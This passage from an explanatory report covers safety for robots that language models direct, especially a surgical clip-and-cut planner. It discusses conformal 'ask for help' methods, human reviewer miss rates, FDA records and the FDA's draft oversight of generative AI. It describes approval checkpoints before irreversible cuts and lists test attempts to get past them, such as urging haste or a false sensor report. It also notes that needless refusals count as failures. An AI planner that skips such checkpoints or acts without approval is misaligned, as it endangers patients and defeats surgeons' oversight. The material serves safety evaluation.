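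For each scene, KnowNo's language model proposes several possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. The method has five steps:

1. Developers collect a calibration set of $N$ scenes and mark the correct option in each.
2. They score each scene as $\kappa_i = 1 - f_i$, where $f_i$ is the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
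3. They choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, rounded up to a whole number, is $\hat q$.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1 - \hat q$.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose developers have nine surgical scenes and accept an error rate of 20%. The model's confidences in the correct options are 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.47, 0.30 and 0.12. Each score is one minus the confidence, so the scores run from 0.04 to 0.88. The threshold position is $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, and the eighth-lowest score is 0.70, so the robot will keep any option with a confidence of at least 0.30.

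| Option | "Cut the left tube" | "Cut the cystic duct" |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the cystic duct | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Cut the artery | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Place another clip | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Pull the gallbladder aside | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Result | Two options remain, so the robot asks | One option remains, so it goes ahead |

The guarantee is that the set of remaining options, $C(x)$, contains the correct one, $y$, with at least the chosen probability:

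$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

KnowNo does not need accurate confidences from the model to meet its target. It still met the target when Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of content, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes, so a threshold set on healthy pig gallbladders has no guarantee on inflamed human ones. KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. If the duct labels in that text were swapped, the robot could cut the wrong duct without asking.

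The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. Roughly 10% of operations lack a critical view of safety, and a planner with 90% coverage could be wrong in all of them and still meet its target. Calibrating separately for each kind of case can help. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this with class-conditional conformal prediction, to limit how often a system rewords a robot's instruction when the new wording would bring no improvement. For surgery, developers would need enough difficult cases to calibrate on and a reliable way to recognize them.

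Low error rates require many calibration scenes. The position in step 3 cannot exceed $N$, so the lowest usable error rate is $1/(N+1)$. With nine scenes, that rate is 10%, and reaching one error in 1,000 requires at least 999 scenes. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes and tightened the threshold so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee would hold for their specific calibration set. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by its least confident step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

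Their robots met the planning targets but needed a lot of help:

| Test on a real robot | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Trials with a request for help | Tasks completed if the robot never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Moving objects in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

In the kitchen, the robot failed to complete some correctly planned tasks because of errors in execution, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A surgeon would probably not tolerate a robot that needed help in most operations and still planned 13% of its tasks wrongly.

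### Later work on asking for help

*INSIGHT* (2025) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which can run into trouble partway through a movement. It trains a separate model to predict when help is needed and compares that model with conformal prediction. Some of the tests use unfamiliar objects and positions, where the conformal guarantee no longer formally holds.

A robot can also ask for help when several versions of its model produce different outputs. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) used five versions of a network that moves tissue into a desired shape, and no language model. The robot asked a person to take over if the change in disagreement between the outputs after the first step crossed a threshold. In 40 trials on chicken and beef tissue, the robot alone would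 have succeeded 47.5% of the time. With requests for help, the success rate was 95%, including tasks the person finished.

When the robot used disagreement about position to decide whether to ask for help, it failed to ask in two of the 21 trials in which it needed help and asked needlessly in four of the other 19. When it also used disagreement about rotation, it failed to ask in only one trial but asked needlessly in nine.

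A problem can arise before the robot makes any plan if a spoken command is unclear. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, had a language model rate each instruction's ambiguity from 0 to 10 in five ways, for example by looking for vague wording or a risk of injury. The system then used conformal prediction to compare the average rating and the disagreement between ratings with those of labelled examples, and could classify the instruction as clear, ambiguous or uncertain. An ambiguous or uncertain result could prompt a question. For example, "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" counted as ambiguous.

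The abstract reports accuracy above 60%, but the detailed results are higher, at 70% for Llama 3.2 and 82.5% for Gemma 3 on 40 instructions. Llama correctly classified 16 of the 20 ambiguous instructions and 12 of the 20 clear ones, while Gemma correctly classified 17 and 16. Each model caught only three of the five instructions whose ambiguity could endanger a patient. Davila and colleagues also calibrated on 40 instructions and do not say whether these were the same ones. If they were, the accuracy figures are probably too high. Both models are small and well over a year old, so a current one may do better, but five dangerous examples are too few to establish how often any model would miss such instructions.

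### When a reviewer adds protection

A reviewer who works after an automatic gate sees only the plans that the gate has passed. If $p$ is the share of unsafe plans, $m_g$ the share of those that the gate misses and $m_r$ the share of the gate's misses that the reviewer also misses, then the share of plans that are unsafe and still reach the robot is

$$p \times m_g \times m_r.$$

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 2% of plans are unsafe and the gate misses 5% of those.

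| Safeguards | Unsafe plans that reach the robot, per 10,000 plans |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Gate only | 10 |
| Gate, and a reviewer who misses 30% of what it passed | 3 |
| Gate, and a reviewer who misses 90% of what it passed | 9 |

Developers have to measure the reviewer's miss rate, $m_r$, on the unsafe plans that the gate passes. A reviewer who misses 30% of 200 unsafe plans misses 60 of them, and those 60 could include all ten that passed the gate. This is likely when the gate catches obvious errors, such as steps in the wrong order, but passes plans with mislabelled ducts.

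The reviewer also has very few errors to find. If the gate blocks no safe plans, about one plan in 980 that reaches the reviewer is unsafe, so someone who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches seven of the ten unsafe plans but wrongly rejects 1% of the 9,800 safe ones would reject 14 safe plans for every unsafe one caught.

A weak reviewer can make the system worse if engineers relax the gate because a person is checking. With the reviewer who misses 90%, the benefit disappears once the gate's miss rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. With the reviewer who misses 30%, the gate's miss rate can rise to almost 17% before the benefit disappears. The law may require a human reviewer in any case, but this does not lower the reviewer's miss rate.

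### Helping the reviewer

Explanations helped people judge plans in Chen and colleagues' study. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations. An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against something the planner did not produce, such as the live image.

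Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, so the order alone may matter less than expected. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians also answered first and then had to check every source, but they still gave up correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. The study had no group without these forced checks, so the checks may still have prevented some errors.

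With staged approval, a person consents at several points instead of once. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, some users took part in both planning and execution but found it hard to control individual actions because the software ran each sequence automatically. A surgical system should therefore pause just before an irreversible step. The separate lock on the rabbit robot's heated tool created such a pause, as did the manual change from clip applier to scissors in the SRT-H trials.

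A preview can show the reviewer where the tool will go. The tunnel robot's interface displayed its planned path, but Jiang and colleagues did not compare supervisors with and without that display. For the clip-and-cut task, a preview could draw the closing scissors over the live image. The surgeon would first mark the duct without seeing the planner's choice, and the software would allow the cut only if the mark matched that choice. Marking the duct would take a few seconds and, unlike a yes-or-no approval, would require the surgeon to look at the anatomy. It would not help if the surgeon and the planner both mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, so a trial should include recordings of misleading anatomy.

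## Records of robots in clinical and factory use

Hospitals and factories have used robots for decades, and their records cover far more work than any experiment. Most of these records describe surgeons steering instruments by hand or factory arms repeating fixed programs. Almost none involve a language model that drives an actuator.

### What cleared surgical robots do

Lee and colleagues searched the databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023.

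| Level of autonomy | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0% | – |

Each of the three level 3 robots does one narrow job, and none has to work out from a camera image which of two tubes to cut. TSolution One plans how to shape a knee or hip bone and then mills it while the surgeon watches. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from a prostate and positions the needle guide and the stopper that limits the needle's depth. ARTAS iX selects and harvests hair follicles for transplant.

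Only two of the 49 robots, Senhance and Cirq, had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions. Between them, the two robots use these features to help align a scan with the patient, move the endoscope camera and take 3D measurements. Three more companies advertised machine learning that the FDA summaries of their robots do not mention, and Lee and colleagues did not investigate why. The public record is therefore an unreliable guide to which robots use machine learning.

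The 86% is a share of robot models, so a system used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one that hardly sold. The census ended in December 2023, but the picture has changed little since. Surgeons still control the camera and instruments on da Vinci systems, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) operating autonomously on a living person.

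### The humanoid robots of July 2026

Surgeons controlled humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from two live pigs, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Because the robots were under surgeons' control and human trials are still to come, the operations are a much smaller change than they could suggest.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgeon's console with a headset, hand controls and a foot pedal. Software converted the surgeon's hand movements into movements of the humanoid robot's wrists, which held ordinary keyhole instruments, so the robot had level 1 autonomy.

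The team clipped the cystic duct and closed the artery by conventional keyhole surgery because no clip applier fitted the robot. They moved one robot arm aside to do this, then resumed operating with the robot.

The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team set up, recalibrated or repositioned the robot eight times in the first and four times in the second, partly because the pigs' breathing and a slow drift of the robot's base moved the points where the instruments entered the body. The second pig had a minor bile spill and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled with suction and heat. The team finished both operations with the robot.

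Accounts differ on how many robots took part. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two humanoids performing the second operation side by side. Liang and colleagues report that a second humanoid held the camera and pulled tissue aside only briefly, during the first operation, and that people did most of the assisting in both. Their account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and they ran the operations.

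When surgeons moved pegs across a training board in laboratory tests, they averaged 560 seconds and 6.25 errors with the humanoid, compared with 118 seconds and 1.33 errors with a da Vinci Xi. The humanoid's tool tip followed a straight line to within about 1.3 mm but typically strayed about 10 mm from a circle. The university also quotes one of the surgeons as saying that the humanoid is just as precise as a dedicated surgical robot, but these results don't support that. In the earlier example, the two clips were only 6 mm apart, so a 10 mm error could put the scissors outside them even if a planner had chosen the right place to cut.

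### Reports of injuries and recalls

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) covers 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 8.6% an instrument operated in an unintended way.

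Surgeons controlled these robots, but the reports are also relevant to language-based planners, because a validator would approve a correct plan without detecting that a robot's scissors were about to break.

*As AI Enters the Operating Room, Reports Arise of Botched Surgeries and Misidentified Body Parts*, a Reuters investigation published in February 2026, examines the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The manufacturer added machine learning to TruDi in 2021. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From late 2021 to November 2025, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. The reported injuries include a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to an artery.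 In most of the injury cases, TruDi allegedly showed an instrument in the wrong position.

TruDi has no language model and does not move anything by itself, but a wrong position is also the kind of error a surgical planner's checks are least able to catch.

The increase from one injury to ten doesn't prove that the AI caused any of the injuries. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations before it had AI and in 10,000 afterwards. The injury rate would then be one in 1,000 in both periods. The FDA's database does not record how many operations took place, so nobody can calculate injury rates from it. Many incidents also go unreported, one incident can produce several reports, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to report incidents they otherwise wouldn't have. The FDA does not confirm that the device caused the injury before it publishes a report. To separate the effect of the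 AI from other causes, investigators would need the system's logs and data from comparable operations without the AI feature.

Recalls are a little more reliable, because a company or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which shows that faults often surface soon after a device reaches the market. These figures cannot be used to estimate an injury rate for robots, because most of the devices analyse images or measurements and a recall can be as simple as a software update.

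### UpDoc, a language model beside a fixed protocol

The closest thing to a cleared medical device with a language model is UpDoc, a prescription app rather than a robot. It tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281.

According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The app calculates the dose using only the clinician's protocol, and by default it can change the dose by no more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

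According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, any update the company makes under its pre-approved plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Neither document mentions a language model. UpDoc (2026) did so six months later, when it announced the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, likewise describes a language model that handles the conversation and a locked algorithm that sets the dose.

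This seems to conflict with later government statements. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. MedTech Dive added that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although the same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive.

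Both accounts can be true if the FDA classifies a device by the function it reviewed. Here that function is a dose calculation, which is not generative, and the clearance summary describes voice and chat as ways to enter data. This explanation fits the documents best, but they don't confirm it. When UpDoc made its announcement, the consultancy Innolitics noted in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that UpDoc might have meant a newer clearance that was not yet public. The version that the FDA reviewed may also have had no language model.

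The clearance is weak evidence about language models. The company tested the software, its security and its usability, but did no clinical testing for the application. Innolitics traces the product to a randomized trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for insulin, but that trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before the company was reported to be using GPT-4.

Innolitics also says the main remaining risk is that the language model extracts the wrong facts from the conversation. Suppose a patient says "one-seventeen" and the model records a blood sugar of 170. The first value is within a typical target range of 80 to 130 and the second is well above it, so the protocol could correctly calculate an increase that the patient doesn't need. The default limit would keep a 20-unit dose from rising above 24 units in one step. This error is similar to the mislabelled duct, but here the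 limit restricts how much harm one mistake can do, and the patient can still question the dose before injecting it.

Other medical uses of generative AI are at an earlier stage or outside the usual approval process, and the two products described here do not move robots. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorization. One participant offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. In November 2026, the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation, which is not a clearance, to software that drafts radiology reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

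### Injuries and deployments in factories

*Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of those workers were doing maintenance.

*Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

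| Type of robot | Accidents | People injured | Typical injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The true number of injuries is higher because employers have to report only the most serious cases, such as amputations and hospital admissions, and the database leaves out states that run their own safety programmes. The database also does not require employers to record what kind of software chose the robot's movement, so an accident involving a robot directed by a language model could look like any other robot accident.

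The maintenance deaths point to a particular danger with language-directed robots. A technician inside the fence depends on the robot staying still. If a colleague outside says, "Carry on with the housings," the planner may restart the robot unless it has input showing that a person is inside. A lock on the power supply protects the technician regardless of the planner's output.

Few language-directed robots work in factories so far. Google DeepMind's November 2026 announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the humanoids on the Mercedes-Benz lines as a proof of concept. The robots' 96% success rate doesn't show whether a failure was a missed grasp, a dropped bracket or a collision.

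The company Figure has published more about running time, reporting in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) that its humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. It is unclear how much of this work depended on a model that takes language instructions. Even if nobody was hurt, 1,250 hours would be too few to show that the robots are safe. Calculated as for the eight gallbladders, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be one every 417 hours, or roughly five a year for a robot that works 40 hours a week.

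### The missing records

No public figures exist for injuries involving language-directed robots or for their hours of use. Records of near misses are also missing. If a robot reaches for the wrong duct and the surgeon stops it, the patient is unharmed and the event may never be reported to a regulator. In a factory, a protective stop may leave only a line in the controller's log.

| Missing record | What it would show |
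|---|---|
| Hours of use, and the number of plans and irreversible actions | How often failures occur |
| Commands that a gate refused, with a later judgment of each | How many hazards the gate catches and how much work it interrupts |
| Stops and takeovers by people, with the reason | Near misses that the automatic checks did not prevent |
| The instruction, plan, images and model version | Whether the fault lay in the language, the vision or the movement |
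| What the reviewer saw and approved | Whether a person could reasonably have caught the error |

The last record matters because a surgeon who approves a bad plan may appear in the report as the cause of the injury. Without the plan and the image the surgeon saw, an investigator could classify a planner's mistake as an ordinary surgical error.

The FDA is considering whether to rely more on monitoring after sale for generative AI devices, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Such monitoring would have to record which model version was in use, because language models change often. If a company replaces the language model that plans a robot's actions after 10,000 hours without an injury, those hours are still evidence about the safety of the arm and its brakes, but much weaker evidence about the new model's decisions.

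## What medical-device regulators ask for

Regulators have no records of a surgical robot's everyday use when they decide whether it may go on sale. General medical-device rules in the United States and the European Union already cover a surgical robot that a language model directs, but the recent American documents on autonomy and generative AI are mostly drafts or requests for comment.

Acts of Congress and FDA regulations are binding. One such regulation, the Quality Management System Regulation, covers how a company designs, documents and makes its devices. It took effect on February 2, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda*. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. It describes an approach the agency recommends, but a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. The FDA publishes draft guidance to get comments on recommendations it may later adopt, and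 discussion papers to get comments before it has settled on any recommendations.

### Routes to the US market

The FDA puts devices in Class I, II or III, with Class III for the highest risk. Most devices with AI reached the market through a 510(k) submission, the route for moderate-risk devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, technology and performance. If no such device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, and the FDA decides what controls the new type of device needs. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including trials on patients.

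Equivalence would be hard to show for a planner that decides when to cut a duct. The robot's arms and scissors might match those of an older system, but a surgeon decides when to cut on the older system. The three level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found are not close matches either, since they work on bone, prostates and hair follicles.

Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, thinks the agency could clear an agentic device, meaning one that plans and carries out several steps, if its function is bounded and supervised. The manufacturer would use a 510(k) if a comparable device exists, and De Novo otherwise. But Innolitics was writing about agentic devices in general, and the FDA could well demand premarket approval for a planner whose mistakes can kill.

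Developers need an investigational device exemption from the FDA and the approval of an ethics board before they treat anyone in a US trial of an experimental robot that poses a significant risk.

### The September 2026 draft on surgical robots

In September 2026, the FDA released a 50-page draft guidance on the evidence that manufacturers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), it covers system stability and delay, the motion and position of instruments, the surgeon's view, software, wireless links, cybersecurity and sterilization. It also covers clinical data, labelling and training.

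Much of this evidence concerns whether the robot carries out a command accurately. If a surgeon or a planner sends the scissors to a point 7 mm along the duct, such tests can measure how far from that point the scissors arrive and how long they take, but not whether the point is on the right duct.

The draft applies to robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the FDA says some of the recommendations may still be relevant to the excluded systems.

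It is unclear whether a clip-and-cut planner would count as supervised or autonomous. If the surgeon approves every cut, the robot is under supervision. But slides from the FDA's device centre describe autonomous devices as ones that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention, with surgical robots that have autonomous assistance features as an example. A planner that chooses the tube, the clip positions and when to cut makes several decisions, even if a surgeon approves each one.

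Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. In a November 23 letter, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, the manufacturers' trade association, asked the agency to make its recommendations more risk-based and less prescriptive (Struck 2026, *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*).

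The questions about simulation also matter for planners. The *SUFIA* robot handed over needles much less reliably on a phantom than in simulation, so a manufacturer that relied on simulation alone would have overestimated its reliability.

### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA devoted a public workshop on December 2 and 3, 2026, to the robots that the draft leaves out. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency said it wanted to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients how to weigh the benefits and risks of these devices. According to Medmarc, the programme covered terminology, technical considerations, future policy and devices not yet on the market.

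The FDA has authorized more than 50 robotic systems, and "developments in multiple fields" have sped up progress on autonomy, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Such a workshop can inform policy but cannot create requirements. More guidance may follow, because AI and surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

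### The planner on the FDA's risk grid

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper from August 18, 2026. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations about evidence, so applying it to the clip-and-cut planner can only illustrate what the agency might ask for.

Comments closed on October 19, and formal policy could take months or years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

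The paper grades each function of a device on two axes. One axis is the severity of the harm if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions. Different versions of the planner would occupy all four:

| What the planner does | Position on the activity axis |
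|---|---|
| Labels the cystic duct on the surgeon's screen | Informational, non-directive |
| Tells the surgeon to cut now | Informational, action-directing |
| Cuts after the surgeon approves | Action-taking, supervised by a professional |
| Cuts without asking | Action-taking, fully autonomous |

Risk depends on the severity of a mistake's consequences as well as the software's independence. In one of the FDA's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. In any of the four rows, a wrong output from the planner could lead to the common bile duct being cut through, so the consequences would be severe. The version that cuts after approval would be close to the grid's highest-risk corner.

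The FDA is considering placing measurement and signal-processing functions higher on the consequences axis, because users often cannot check the basis for the output. The same argument applies to an on-screen duct label when fat and inflammation hide the duct, even though the surgeon still does the cutting.

The grid also treats supervision as a protection, but the evidence on reviewers suggests it can be a weak one. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the computer's suggestion was wrong. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that, in the FDA's view, it may sometimes be necessary to evaluate the human-AI team rather than the AI alone. For the planner, this would mean counting the wrong cuts that the surgeon and planner make together.

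Covington points out that the FDA does not connect positions on the grid to device Classes I to III or specify how much evidence each position would require. A developer could place the planner correctly on the grid and still not know whether the FDA wants evidence from 50 operations or 5,000.

### Benchmarks for the whole device

The FDA is considering an approach to premarket evidence modelled on how hospitals assess doctors without testing them on every case they might meet. A manufacturer cannot test every input to a device that accepts ordinary language, so it would test a range of the device's abilities and then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions.

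Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. A manufacturer would choose the ones relevant to its device. The right-hand column gives possible tests for the clip-and-cut planner.

| Element | Possible test for the planner |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger and escalating | Cover the duct with blood and see whether the planner calls the surgeon |
| Staying within scope | Ask it to cut a structure unrelated to the operation |
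| Calibration and deferral | Give it scenes without a critical view of safety |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Check the order of clips and cuts in normal and unusual anatomy |
| Gathering information | See whether it requests a better camera angle before naming an unclear duct |
| Quantitative analysis | Check the distances between the clips and the cut |
| Communication | Measure whether its wording helps surgeons find planted errors |
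| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeat and reword the same command |
| Performance in subgroups | Compare results across patient groups and surgeons' accents |
| Agentic competence | Test whether it plans safely, notices failed tools and stops for approval |

Under the FDA's proposal, unnecessary refusals and alarms would also count as failures. A planner that called the surgeon before every movement would therefore do badly, even if it never cut the wrong duct.

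The manufacturer would have to test the finished device as people will use it, including its prompts, checks and screens. A good score for the language model alone would not be enough. This makes sense here because a model's performance depends on how engineers connect it to the robot's arm.

The FDA suggests that whoever judges a model's answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even when the judge is another language model. An independent judge model can still make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates, so surgeons should check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

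The comparison with doctors also has limits. When a surgeon passes an anatomy exam and performs well in supervised operations, examiners can reasonably expect the surgeon to handle many similar cases. Language models' abilities are more uneven, as their results with the simulated humanoid showed. A planner could answer every question about bile duct anatomy correctly and still mislabel the duct during an operation.

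FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* raises the more basic objection that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device with variable outputs. Manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from those written requirements. A requirement such as "recognize when the anatomy is too unclear to continue" is much harder to write than the clip rule, because surgeons may disagree about which scenes are too unclear.

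### Human checkpoints before irreversible actions

Agentic competence is the element closest to the robot's decision to act. It covers planning within safe limits, recognizing that a tool has failed, and stopping at human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is also asking whether fewer opportunities for human review should lead to extra oversight.

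The natural checkpoint for the clip-and-cut planner is just before the scissors close. Approval at the start of the operation would be too early, because neither the surgeon nor the planner can yet check whether the clips have closed.

The planner could provide this checkpoint itself by deciding to ask the surgeon before the cut. Even if it asked in all of 300 independent test operations, the 95% upper bound on its rate of skipping the question would be 1%. Alternatively, engineers could add a lock that keeps the scissors open until the surgeon presses a button. The FDA proposes to evaluate the whole device, so the lock would count as part of the device's performance. The lock is also easier to verify than the planner, since engineers can examine the lock's circuit or a few lines of software.

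The tests should include attempts to get past the checkpoint, such as the surgeon saying "hurry up", a sensor reporting a clip that is not there, or the video freezing after an earlier approval. The device should ask for the surgeon's approval again if the scene has changed since it was given, because the tube it applied to may have moved.

A checkpoint protects the patient only if the surgeon notices the error. The FDA published final guidance on human factors in May 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). The agency still expects manufacturers to identify critical tasks, reduce risks from use through design as far as possible, and test the device with users, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA updates landmark human factors guidance*. A surgeon's approval of a cut by the robot would surely be a critical task.

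These tests can be small. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommended at least 15 participants from each group of users, which is often enough to find a confusing screen. But if 15 surgeons each saw one planted error and caught it, the upper bound on their miss rate would still be 18%. Measuring the reviewer's contribution to safety would take a larger study.

### Five ways to confirm performance

The FDA is considering five kinds of clinical confirmation and does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Innolitics presents them in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the planner, they might look like this:

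| Method | What developers could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the planner on recordings of past operations | The surgeon's movements determine every image |
| Shadow deployment | Run it silently during live operations | It never has to recover from its own mistakes |
| Standardized patient interactions | Rehearse operations on phantoms, with staff following a script | Phantoms don't bleed or heal like patients |
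| Clinician adjudication | Have surgeons judge its proposals in real cases | They may share the planner's visual illusion |
| Prospective study | Let the robot operate under supervision and follow the patients | Rare injuries require very large numbers |

The FDA's third method uses trained actors as patients, which suits a chatbot that asks about symptoms. An anaesthetized patient does not talk to the planner, so the closest equivalent is a rehearsed operation in which the surgeon's commands and interruptions are scripted.

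Shadow deployment is the silent trial suggested earlier for SRT-H. If a planner named the structure it would cut in 3,000 operations and was right every time, the upper bound on its rate of choosing the wrong duct would be about 0.1%. That is below even the lower estimate of how often surgeons cause major bile duct injuries. This would be good evidence that the planner can recognize the right structure in similar patients, but developers would still need trials in which the robot operates.

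They would also need a fair comparison. For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would receive without it. Here, that care would come from an experienced surgeon, so doing better than no treatment would prove very little.

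The agency acknowledges that these designs may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness and asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes. Separate limits for the planner's wrong-duct proposals, early cuts and needless stops would be sensible, because a single accuracy figure could hide a few catastrophic errors among thousands of easy decisions.

### Monitoring in place of some premarket evidence

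The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if manufacturers monitored the device more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring:

- repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after certain changes;
- having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs;
- watching for gradual changes in the patients, the data or the model that make performance worse.

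Innolitics strongly favours this exchange. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says the exchange would save manufacturers money, which would benefit its own clients.

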